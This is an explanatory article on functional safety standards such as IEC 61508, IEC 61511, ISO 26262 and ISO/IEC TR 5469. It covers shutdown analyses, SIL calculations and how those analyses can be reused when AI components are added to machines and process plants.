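# Functional safety standards and the reuse of their shutdown analyses for AI systems

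## What a shutdown analysis contains

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. One example is a temperature sensor in an electric motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats. Insulation that can withstand the heat guards against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to sense or switch anything. Both examples come from IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to its standard IEC 61508.

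IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as emergency shutdown in chemical plants, railway signalling and fly-by-wire controls in aircraft. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, dates it to 1997 and notes that the British safety regulator uses it to judge whether an operator has reduced risk as far as English law requires. Some industries have their own versions. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, and ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The second edition of IEC 61508 is in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the third.

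Under these standards, engineers have to show that a dangerous machine can reach a safe condition in time, and that the equipment that gets it there will fail rarely enough. The standards have no single name for this argument and spread it across a hazard assessment, a requirements specification and reliability calculations. Here, *shutdown analysis* means the part that specifies the safe state, what triggers the move to it, the time allowed, the equipment that performs it and how often that equipment may fail. Companies are now putting AI in and around machines whose shutdown analysis predates it, and running software agents that no such analysis covered. How much of an old analysis still applies depends on what it contains and what its writers assumed.

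### Hazard, risk and the two kinds of system

Functional safety standards define some common words more narrowly than everyday usage does. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, whether caused directly or through damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system can still have accidents. According to Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, the standard defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

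Ladkin thinks little of this. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads when he wrote, and people went on driving, so German society did in some sense accept the risk. On the standard's definitions German roads were therefore safe, and so were everybody else's, whatever their toll. The objection is a fair one, but it leaves the method standing. What it brings out is where the method gets its target: somebody outside the standard, usually a regulator or the operating company, has to pick the frequency of harm that counts as tolerable, and every result is relative to that choice. The draft scope of the third edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, likewise leaves the choice of reliability level for a given risk to the sector concerned. (BSI is the British standards body.)

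IEC 61508 calls the dangerous machine the equipment under control. A control system keeps it running the way its operators want. A protection system, separate from both, is usually idle and acts only when the control system has failed or can no longer control the process. Engineers call each such occasion a demand.

Risk calculations treat control systems differently from protection systems. Under IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), the process-industry safety standard (since revised), designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. They also may not claim that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more. Within these limits, they do not have to build the control system to the safety standard. Designers may also assign safety functions to the control system, but it then becomes a safety-related system and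 must meet the full requirements.

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state when a given hazard threatens. IEC's guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis establishes that when somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the machine must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A separate risk assessment determines how reliably this function must work, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often workers open the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). In the guide's example, the result is safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on IEC 61508's scale of 1 to 4, where 4 is the most reliable.

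The switch, circuit, motor and brake perform the safety function together, so a very good switch does not make the function SIL 2 if the brake is worn.

### What counts as a safe state

IEC 61508-4 defines the safe state as the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved. IEC 61511-1 defines it as the state of the process when safety is achieved. A glossary from the manufacturer Schneider Electric includes a similarly worded definition from a standard for motor drives.

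This definition of a safe state is nearly empty, but IEC attached a useful note to the process version. A plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way out of danger. For some situations, according to the note, "a safe state exists only so long as the process is continuously controlled", and that control may be needed briefly or indefinitely. Engineers therefore call two different things safe. A valve that a spring holds shut is fail-passive because it stays shut without power or a computer. A vessel whose contents keep producing heat after the feed stops is in an active safe state, because it needs running pumps and working instruments to stay safe.

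The 2018 text of ISO 26262-1 defines a safe state in different words, as an operating mode of an item, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, reproduces this definition. An item is a system or combination of systems that provides a vehicle function.

The IEC and ISO definitions of a safe state allow much the same level of risk, since IEC's "safety" already means freedom from unacceptable risk. But IEC's definition describes the condition of the plant, while ISO's describes a mode of the vehicle's electronics. That mode need not involve stopping anything. For example, a driver-assistance function that has switched itself off and lit a warning lamp can be in its safe state while the car is travelling at 120 km/h.

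The other difference is the phrase "in case of a failure". A pressure vessel can head for danger because somebody blocked an outlet, with every instrument in perfect order, and IEC's definition covers that. ISO's does not reach beyond failures, and the scope matches: ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) deals with hazards that come from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. A car whose electronics do exactly what their designers built, and which still drives into danger, is outside it. (ISO has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for that case.)

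### An overpressure trip, step by step

In an invented example with round figures, a pump fills a vessel through an inlet line. The vessel normally runs at 8 bar and its design limit is 12 bar. In the worst credible upset, a control fault opens the inlet valve fully and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second.

The analysis starts with the safe state, which here is no more flow into the vessel. Engineers have to specify this in terms of equipment, as "inlet shut-off valve closed, feed pump stopped", and define what counts as success, including whether the valve must seal tightly or may let a trickle through. A spring closes the valve if it loses power, which makes the state fail-passive. IEC also requires the shutdown to hold until somebody resets it, unless the specification provides otherwise. A trip that released itself as soon as the pressure fell could restart the plant with the fault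 still in place.

The designers next choose the trigger. They need a measurement that reveals the hazard early and a trip point above the normal range but far enough below the limit to leave room for sensor error and for the response itself. They set it at 10 bar. A lower setting would give more time to respond but cause more spurious trips, where the plant stops for no reason. Spurious trips are expensive, and restarting a plant brings its own risks, so IEC requires the specification to state the maximum acceptable spurious trip rate. It also requires a manual way to operate the shutdown, such as an emergency stop button that bypasses the trip's logic unit, unless the specification says otherwise.

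Then the designers compare how long the safety function takes to act with the process safety time, which is how long the plant takes to reach the point of harm. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, follows IEC 61508-2 in defining this as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. If the pressure rises from 8 bar to 12 bar at 0.1 bar a second, the process safety time is 40 seconds.

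A note from the Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) instead measures process safety time from the trip point, because the moment of the initiating event may be impossible to determine. This gives the vessel 20 seconds, compared with 40 from the initiating event. In the same note, InstMC quotes a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time, and asks what the rule is based on. The rule limits the response to less than 10 seconds if the process safety time is 20 seconds, but to less than 20 if it is 40. A shutdown that takes 20 seconds from the trip point finishes just as the vessel reaches its design limit, with no margin.

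Gould (2025), in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* of the refining magazine PTQ, describes process safety time analysis as the calculation that proves a safety function can respond before failure conditions occur. A table in the magazine divides process safety time into the time to trip and the response time available after the trip. A speaker on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis calls the definition of process safety time only partially helpful for setting response times. He prefers "maximum equipment response time", a concept he says machinery standards already use.

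In the invented vessel, the sensor needs 1 second, the logic 0.5 seconds and the valve 6 seconds to close. The total is 7.5 seconds, by which time the pressure has reached 10.75 bar. Real cases are less exact. In an example published in PTQ, a total loss of spray water makes a temperature rise quickly. A trip at 400°C must isolate the system before the wall of a pipe at the edge of the unit reaches 280°C. The available time comes from a dynamic simulation, but the response time is only an estimate of 15 to 60 seconds. According to the article, the margin should be sufficient, but the instrumentation engineer would have to confirm it.

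Automotive safety uses the same comparison under other names. ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the time from a fault in the item to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes this interval as similar to process safety time and compares it with the fault handling time interval, which is the time taken to detect the fault and react to it. The fault handling interval has to be shorter.

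Once the times are settled, the designers assign equipment. The usual chain is a sensor, a logic solver (the unit that decides whether to trip) and a final element, most often a valve. The hard part is keeping the chain separate from the control system. Suppose both share one pressure transmitter and it sticks at a low reading. The controller responds by opening the inlet further, but the logic solver never receives a reading of 10 bar, so it does not trip. Because a single fault can create the demand and disable the protection against it in this way, the IEC forbids such sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

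Separate devices can still fail together. For example, two transmitters on the same dirty process can clog in the same week. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The IEC requires them to check for such failures between protection layers and between those layers and the control system.

The last step is to set the integrity target. Demands on the trip come from failures of the control system, and IEC does not allow the analysis to assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 demands a year. If the company will tolerate the vessel passing its design limit once in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 times a year, dividing that rate by the demand rate gives 0.0057. The trip may therefore fail, on average, in no more than about one demand in 175.

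### The SIL bands and the PFDavg formula

For functions that wait for rare demands, the standards use the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). For functions that must work all the time, or that face demands more than about once a year, they use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A dangerous failure of a continuously working function can lead to harm without a second failure, so a probability "per demand" would mean little. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range on either scale.

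| SIL | PFDavg (rare demands) | Risk reduction | PFH (frequent or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The required 0.0057 falls in the SIL 2 band. IEC discourages the process industry from using SIL 4 because that level is hard to reach and harder to maintain over the years. It tells designers to consider changing the process or adding more layers of protection instead.

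Whether the trip meets its target depends on undetected failures. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, a guidance document from the British regulator, separates safe failures, which can cause a spurious trip, from dangerous ones, which may stop the system working when the plant needs it. A dangerous failure that the system's own diagnostics miss stays hidden until the next demand or the next proof test, a periodic test meant to find such faults. The longer it has been since the last test, the more likely the system is to have a hidden failure. Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden* therefore describes PFDavg, in its simplest form, as a function of failure rates and test intervals.

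For a single chain with no redundancy the approximation is:

PFDavg ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between proof tests. Just after a test the probability of a hidden failure is zero. It then grows almost in a straight line, to about λ × T just before the next test, and the average of a straight line from zero is half its final value. (The exact curve is 1 − e^(−λt), which bends very slightly below the line. At rates like these the difference is negligible.)

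Suppose the sensor, logic and valve together suffer one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, and technicians test the chain every year (8,760 hours). Then PFDavg is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. That is within the SIL 2 band and below the company's maximum of 0.0057. With 0.088 demands a year, the vessel should exceed its limit about once in 2,600 years.

The result depends on the test interval as much as on the hardware. If the company extends the interval to three years to save on shutdowns, PFDavg rises to 0.013 with the same hardware, the trip drops into the SIL 1 band, and the event expected once in 2,600 years becomes one expected once in 870 years. Duty also affects the rating, since the same equipment on continuous duty, at one dangerous failure per million hours, would be on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

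A PFDavg in the right band is not enough to show that a function meets its SIL. The formula assumes that the failure rate λ is constant, that the test finds every fault and that repairs take no time. IEC also set a minimum level of redundancy that applied whatever the calculated result. In the 2003 edition, a SIL 2 function normally needed sensors and valves that could tolerate one dangerous fault, though simple devices with a good record in earlier use were exempt. After start-up, the operator must keep checking whether the actual failure rates and demand rate match those in the analysis.

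### Failures with a rate and failures without one

That calculation covers only random hardware failures, which happen as parts wear, corrode and crack. Nobody can tell when a given valve will stick, but a large population of similar valves sticks at a fairly steady rate, so it makes sense to assign them a failure rate, λ.

A systematic failure has no such rate. IEC defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from some cause, and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Suppose an engineer enters the trip point as 100 bar instead of the specified 10. The trip will fail on every demand. Replacing the logic unit with another running the same program won't help, nor will having three identical units vote. A proof test may also miss the error if the technician only checks that the valve closes when the signal passes the programmed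 value. IEC lists human error in the specification, hardware and software as typical causes. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

Calculation can't eliminate these failures, so the standards prescribe working methods meant to prevent them, with stricter methods for higher SILs. Engineers follow a fixed life cycle from hazard analysis to decommissioning and verify the output of each phase. In process plants, the application program is often written in a restricted language, such as ladder diagrams, which leaves less room for unexpected behavior than a general-purpose language. An assessment team with at least one senior member from outside the design project must judge the result before the hazard is present.

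For hardware, "SIL 2" refers to a number that field data can support or refute, but for software and design it means that people followed the methods prescribed for that level. The assumption that those methods achieve something comparable to one failure in a hundred demands is a convention rather than a measurement. The IEC acknowledges that many systematic causes can only be assessed qualitatively, given the current state of knowledge. ISO 26262 also covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures. Its automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D (the strictest), specify which requirements and safety measures a development team must apply.

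### Six assumptions

IEC requires the analysts to write down their assumptions, including demand rates, equipment failure rates and any credit for human intervention. Others are so ordinary in a process plant that they hardly look like assumptions. The vessel's analysis needs all six of these:

1. A safe state exists, and it lasts. With its inlet shut and its pump stopped, the vessel can sit there for a month. If the contents react on their own, it cannot, and the designers have to find another safe state or show that cooling and control will keep working for as long as the danger does.

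2. The hazard can be detected. Pressure rises before anything breaks, a cheap instrument reads it, and one threshold separates normal running from trouble. Without a measurable forerunner there is nothing to connect the trip to.

3. There is time. The response fits, with margin, into the interval before harm. This takes knowledge of the worst case as well as of the equipment: if the pressure could climb at 0.5 bar a second, the vessel would go from 10 to 12 bar in 4 seconds and the 7.5-second shutdown would be useless.

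4. The stopping equipment is independent of what it stops. The controller cannot hold the shut-off valve open, change the trip point or fail from the same cause as the trip. Otherwise multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg gives too low a figure, perhaps far too low, because the trip is likeliest to be out of action exactly when the plant needs it.

5. Engineers know how the equipment fails. The valve fails shut when it loses power, the transmitter drifts or sticks, and each of these has a rate. IEC's guide already treats this as an ideal for programmable systems, most of which are too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode or test every possible behaviour.

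6. Stopping one unit creates no hazard elsewhere. One vessel can vent to the flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas, without trouble, while several venting at once may overload it. IEC accordingly requires the specification to define any process states that are safe individually but create a separate hazard when they occur together.

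## Rules for reusing an analysis, and where the standards place AI

Engineers seldom write a shutdown analysis from nothing. They buy a transmitter that its maker has already assessed, swap a valve in a plant that has run for twenty years, or carry a brake controller over from last year's car. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both let them keep the earlier work, provided somebody checks that the assumptions behind it still hold. (The law has separate rules on reusing a manufacturer's documentation.)

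### Parts that arrive with their own evidence

In IEC 61508, a compliant item is a part that its supplier claims satisfies particular clauses of the standard. The supplier of a pressure transmitter doesn't know which vessel the transmitter will protect, so it cannot analyse the hazard. It can work out how the transmitter fails, how often, and which failures the built-in diagnostics catch. The supplier puts these results in a safety manual, with the exact hardware and software version and the conditions under which the results hold, such as the temperature range and the time between proof tests.

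These conditions are assumptions of use, and the designer of the complete safety function has to check them. The plant's operator, who does the proof testing, then becomes responsible for some of them. If the manual assumes clean gas and the vessel holds a liquid that clogs the sensing line, the published failure rate doesn't apply there, even though the transmitter is the same. The SIL belongs to the whole function, and under a note in the draft third edition on BSI's site, no single part gets a final SIL statement. A "SIL 2 transmitter" is therefore one that a designer may consider for a SIL 2 function.

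The counterpart in ISO 26262 is the safety element out of context. For example, a chip maker designs a microcontroller before any carmaker has ordered it, so its engineers have to assume what the safety requirements and the surrounding design will be. They might assume that a separate timer circuit will reset the chip if its program hangs. The carmaker must then compare each assumption with the vehicle's actual design. If the circuit board has no such timer, the carmaker adds one or the chip maker reworks its analysis.

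### Impact analysis after a change

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety system, to establish which hazards, safety functions and documents the change would affect. The team then goes back to the earliest life-cycle phase the change affects and repeats the work from there.

Suppose the operator of the vessel in the earlier example replaces its 6-second shut-off valve with one that takes 12 seconds. The response time goes from 7.5 to 13.5 seconds, so the pressure reaches 11.35 bar instead of 10.75. That is still under the 12 bar limit, but the response time breaks the rule of thumb that it should be less than half of the 20 seconds available. The new valve also has its own failure rate, so the engineers have to recalculate PFDavg. They can keep the rest of the analysis, including the safe state, the trip point and the demand rate.

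For software, the amount of rework depends on the SIL. IEC highly recommends re-verifying the changed module at every level, re-verifying the modules it affects from SIL 2 upwards, and revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and 4. According to the summary of Part 3 from IEC (2026), the third edition adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether a change has broken something.

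ISO 26262 starts with the item, the vehicle-level function. Engineers decide whether the item is new, modified, or unchanged but in new surroundings. For example, emergency braking is the third case if a company moves it from a hatchback to a loaded van without changing the code. The van takes longer to stop, so the old timing analysis no longer applies. The impact analysis lists the safety work the project has to repeat, and someone other than its author reviews the analysis.

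Both procedures depend on tracing a change to its effects. In an ordinary program, an engineer can see which modules call the one that changed and which requirements each of them serves. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of numerical weights, and engineers generally cannot trace a given weight to a given behaviour, so the impact analysis has to mark the whole model as changed.

### Proven in use

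A part that was not developed to IEC 61508 may still qualify as "proven in use" if operating experience with a specific configuration shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. The configuration must be the same, the conditions of use must be the same or close enough, and operating experience counts only if a failure would have been noticed and reported. The company must show that the part meets these conditions, and the assessor checks its argument.

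If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/T, so a company that wants 95% confidence in a rate below one per million hours needs about 3 million failure-free hours. For a function that operates only on demand, the company must count demands instead of hours. To support the vessel's limit of 0.0057 failures per demand with the same confidence, it would need about 525 successful trips without a failure, which would take about 6,000 vessel-years at 0.088 demands a year.

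ISO 26262 has a similar proven-in-use argument for items and elements whose definition and conditions of use match or very nearly match those of a product already on the road. For ASIL D, the strictest level, the rate of observable incidents must be below one per billion hours, at 70% confidence. Demonstrating this takes 1.2 billion hours of operation if no incidents occur. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, accumulate that in three years.

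Retraining a model makes this route harder to use. The new weights are a new configuration, so strictly the count of hours starts again. If the carmaker retrains every three months, each version accumulates 100 million hours before it is replaced, a twelfth of what it needs. After a small change to ordinary software, the company could argue that the altered lines don't affect the safety function and that the old hours still count. It can't argue this when the change is spread over all the weights. The conditions of use may also differ, because companies often retrain when the inputs have changed.

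Continuous learning is harder still. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) warns that continuously improving a model undermines the verification and validation behind its safety integrity, because the model's behaviour moves steadily away from what engineers tested.

A company can still use the old record to test the new model, by playing recorded emergencies through it and checking whether it responds correctly. This works well for a model that only classifies its inputs, but less well for one that steers, because a different steering command would have led to different later sensor readings, which the recording doesn't contain.

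The third edition of IEC 61508 will change this route. IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples among the changes to the annex on proven in use.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 is the main attempt so far to classify AI by how far the existing rules can be applied to it. It is informative only, so it has no requirements to comply with, and it presents its classification as an example. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the full text unchanged.

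The classification has two scales. The usage level describes how closely the AI is tied to a safety function:

- A1: the AI is in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically.
- A2: the AI is in the safety-related system but cannot decide automatically what the function does. It might run diagnostics, for instance.
- B1: developers use AI only while building the system, and the function they build can make automated decisions.
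- B2: developers use AI only while building the system, and the function cannot make automated decisions.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant places demands on it.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

The technology class describes the AI itself. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is only partly covered by those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. For class III, they know of no such methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that execute a neural network are ordinary software and belong to class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

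Whether a model falls in class II or class III depends partly on what engineers know how to demonstrate, so the same model could move from class III to class II if someone finds a way to verify it.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply in part; the developer must add evidence specific to AI | No adequate method known in January 2024 |
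| D | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply |

Level D, the bottom row, matters most for reuse. The model's class makes no difference there, so a company may put even a class III model next to an old shutdown system and keep the shutdown analysis, provided it proves that the two are separate. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning in service, since training at levels A1 to C has to end before the system goes into operation.

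The boundary between levels C and D therefore matters. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the danger. Its developers place the AI at level D, because an independent emergency shutdown with a conventional logic solver performs the safety function, and they note that this level allows online updating. But operators act on the predictions, and if a wrong one persuades them to leave a leak alone, the shutdown will face more demands, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C. The AI could therefore raise the accident rate by influencing operators' decisions, even if its wiring is completely separate from the shutdown's.

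### Backup, supervisor, redundancy

Designers have more options than the table shows, because they can change the architecture around a model instead of trying to verify the model. TR 5469 describes three patterns for doing this, which designers may combine.

The first is a backup. A monitor watches the AI and, when it detects a potentially unsafe situation, switches control to a simpler non-AI controller or cuts the power. If the backup is the old controller or the old trip, its analysis still applies, but the shutdown now depends on the monitor, which is new.

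A monitor can check a model's inputs or its outputs. An input monitor looks for data unlike anything in the training set, on which nobody has tested the model. Simple limits on each input are unlikely to detect such data, especially when there are many inputs. A camera image can have normal brightness and contrast and still show something absent from the training set. A supplier writing a safety manual for a network has the same problem, because the manual should state the conditions under which the evidence holds, and a list of ranges does not describe a training set. Output monitoring is an older technique that compares each output with a known boundary or a second model. The network's own confidence is unreliable without careful calibration, because classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

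The system must switch to the backup while the backup can still reach a safe state, so the time taken to detect the problem counts against the process safety time, as does the rest of the response. If the monitor is itself an AI, the designers must also justify its independence from the model it checks.

In the second pattern, a non-AI supervisor keeps the AI within limits. The AI chooses freely among safe actions, and the supervisor blocks the others. Fixed limits on the output are easy to build but often wrong for anything with momentum. Take a trolley rolling towards a wall at speed v, at distance d, with brakes that slow it at a rate a. It can stop in time only if

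v² / (2a) ≤ d

At 4 m/s with braking at 2 m/s², the trolley needs 4 metres to stop. A supervisor that only caps the motor's power will let it hit the wall, since cutting the power at 1 metre is too late. The supervisor has to track speed and distance, and brake as soon as the stopping distance equals the distance left. Control engineers call the general form of this rule a barrier function. It guarantees that the system stays in the safe region, provided the model of the machine is right and the brakes work. It also makes the system more cautious, and a supervisor that is too strict leaves the AI with nothing useful to decide.

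The remaining pattern, redundancy, combines the outputs of several AI models by voting or averaging. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on the draft of TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani (2022) presented redundancy as necessary when designers have neither a safe backup nor known limits. The published text drops that condition and lists redundancy as an option.

The earlier ordering made more sense, because redundancy carries over least from an old analysis and depends most on independence. Suppose two networks each err on one input in 1,000, and harm requires both to err at once. If their errors are independent, both err on one input in a million. If just 5% of each network's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same mislabelled training images, both err on about one input in 20,000, roughly fifty times as often. TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling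 rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but gives no figure for how much of the shared error this removes. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a failure probability for the pair.

### From the second edition to the third

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has very little on AI. Part 3, on software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for designing software architecture, meaning software that uses AI to work out, while running, how to recover from a fault. IEC makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A designer who uses it anyway has to document the reasons.

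The entry looks like a ban on AI in anything serious, but it covers one narrow use. A neural network that decides whether to trip a machine isn't correcting software faults, and the second edition has no entry for it at all. TR 5469 describes the general position in the same way: mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it outright. (For cars, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, tailors the ISO 26262 development cycle to AI.)

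In the draft third edition, IEC adopts the three technology classes under the name "software technology classes". The scope of the Part 1 draft includes class I software, and class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The scope does not list class III.

A note adds that the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This is reasonable, because a processor fails at random whatever program it is running, but it is also easy to misuse. A processor with one dangerous failure in 10 million hours could run a network that misreads one image in 1,000, and a buyer could not infer the network's error rate from the processor's failure rate.

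The scope of the Part 3 draft is less clear. In the version BSI published, the relevant item applies the document to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. This could mean that Part 3 covers all three classes, which would contradict Part 1, or that somebody deleted the words "does not apply to". The item also runs two words together and cites different clause numbers for the definitions than Part 1 does, so an editing accident seems more likely than a decision to include class III.

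The final draft may have resolved this. IEC (2026) lists definitions of all three classes among the changes to Part 4. For Part 1, it mentions a "clarification" of the scope on AI, human factors and security, and limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The two clauses cited there concern human factors and security. The list of changes to Part 3 has no AI item. One entry moves the guidance on "data driven systems" to its own annex but does not link these systems to machine learning.

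As of December 2026, the third edition is best treated as past its final vote and awaiting publication. This is consistent with the forecast of the consultancy Gofore (2025), which expects the main parts in 2027. Published dates for the edition conflict. The 61508 Association still describes the committee draft for vote as due in early 2026, but national committees finished voting on the Part 3 draft on 16 May 2025. A catalogue of Slovenian standards listed a forecast publication date of September 2026 for that draft, but Part 3 was not published then. The final draft of Part 3 entered the approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to a record of IEC (2026) in the Albanian standards catalogue, and the final vote on both parts closed on 13 November. The catalogue that gives the November date does not include the result and still lists the 2010 edition as the published one.

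TS 22440 is further behind. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains that a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Part 2 is to contain guidance and Part 3 examples. In the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2026), the latest dated step for Part 3 is the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. If IEC kept the wording of the draft third edition, that edition could be published with a route for class II software that refers to an unfinished document.

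### Re-checking only what changed

Frequent model updates make full reassessment expensive, so several groups have proposed ways to redo only part of the work. Most of these methods start from an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. When something changes, engineers find the affected claims and renew only those.

One way to limit how much of an analysis an update invalidates is to define a contract at each component's boundary. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that preserves this contract may need only local reassessment, while one that changes the boundary may invalidate several claims elsewhere. The paper leaves the rules for deciding how much to reassess to future work.

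Whether an analysis can be reused for a retrained model depends on what the contract specifies. If it specifies only that the network receives an image and returns a steering angle ten times a second, every retrained version will satisfy it, including a dangerous one. If it specifies that the angle stays within bounds enforced by an independent supervisor, claims that depend on those bounds still hold after retraining, but the developers have to test the new version for any claims that depend on the network's accuracy.

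Tools can help find the claims that a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews methods that use traceability links, text analysis or machine learning, including one by Cârlan and colleagues with a template for machine-learning components. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also describes how to renew the evidence. Engineers mark in advance the claims that await evidence or need monitoring, and start from those after a change. Software reruns the formal proofs that take little computation, and people review the high-stakes claims.

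A formal proof applies to a simplified description of the system, which is a weakness when the model is updated. If the description assumes that the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, rerunning the proof after retraining will give the same answer even if the miss rate has changed. Somebody has to measure the miss rate again first, and that takes most of the effort. By the same arithmetic as for proven in use, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

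Other proposals compare the new version with the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for systems that keep changing, in which developers use regression tests and incident trends to argue that each version is about as safe as the last. This saves work, but if every update may be 2% worse than the last and still pass, the twentieth can be nearly 50% worse than the original.

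*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other physical AI systems, requires an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change, including fine-tuning. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to core behaviour may require re-evaluating the system. However, developers often cannot tell which kind of change fine-tuning has made until they have done much of the testing that a minor change would let them skip.

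Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, measure change from a fixed reference. Their "delta management" sounds like a comparison between two versions of a compliance file, but it compares behaviour. Certification defines a region B of acceptable states for an autonomous robot and its environment. If S(t) is the robot's state at time t, the signal is its distance from the nearest point of that region:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

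The distance is zero inside the region. If it exceeds an agreed margin, the robot loses some of its permissions or goes back for evaluation. If the environment has drifted, the old baseline no longer applies, and the operator has to recertify the robot or redefine where it may work. Because B does not change between certifications, twenty small losses would add up to one large measured loss.

Eide and Holt concede that nobody can compute Δ as a single number. Operators would instead monitor a set of indirect measurements, with thresholds that someone still has to determine for each kind of robot. For models that change by design, they propose agreeing in advance on an envelope of permitted changes, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for AI in medical devices. An update outside the envelope would require recertification, and every confirmed earlier failure would become a compulsory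 test. These are sensible rules for deciding when to reassess, but they do not reduce the work of reassessment, and Eide and Holt do not settle how to show that an update is inside the envelope.

Monitoring in service cannot fill that gap for rare failures. Suppose an update raises a robot's dangerous failures from one per million hours to one per 100,000. A fleet of 100 robots working around the clock would run for about six weeks, on average, before the first dangerous failure, which would already have happened near somebody by the time monitoring recorded it. Eide and Holt, whose company Wybe Labs develops governance tools for such systems, have not tested the scheme on real or simulated data. They also leave open whether withdrawing a robot's permissions is a safety function that needs a SIL. If it is, it needs a response time and a failure rate like any other shutdown, and ARC-2 does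 not supply them.

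## A process plant that keeps its emergency shutdown and adds AI

A plant with a conventional emergency shutdown is about the easiest place to add AI without redoing the old analysis. The sensors, logic solver and valves stay as they are. The AI either advises the operators or adjusts the process to raise output or save energy, and it cannot hold a shut-off valve open. The safe state, the trip point and the trip's PFDavg can all carry over, but the accident rate may not, because it also depends on how often the trip is needed, and the AI can change that even from outside the shutdown system.

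### Layers of protection

Process plants rarely depend on one safeguard. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on how societies arrange to halt dangerous systems, describes the usual layers. Operators respond to an alarm, the automatic shutdown trips if they fail, and relief valves and physical containment deal with what is left. IEC 61511 covers the automatic shutdown, which it calls a safety instrumented system. The edition in force dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. (What IEC (2026) sells as "IEC 61511:2026" is a bundle of the existing parts.)

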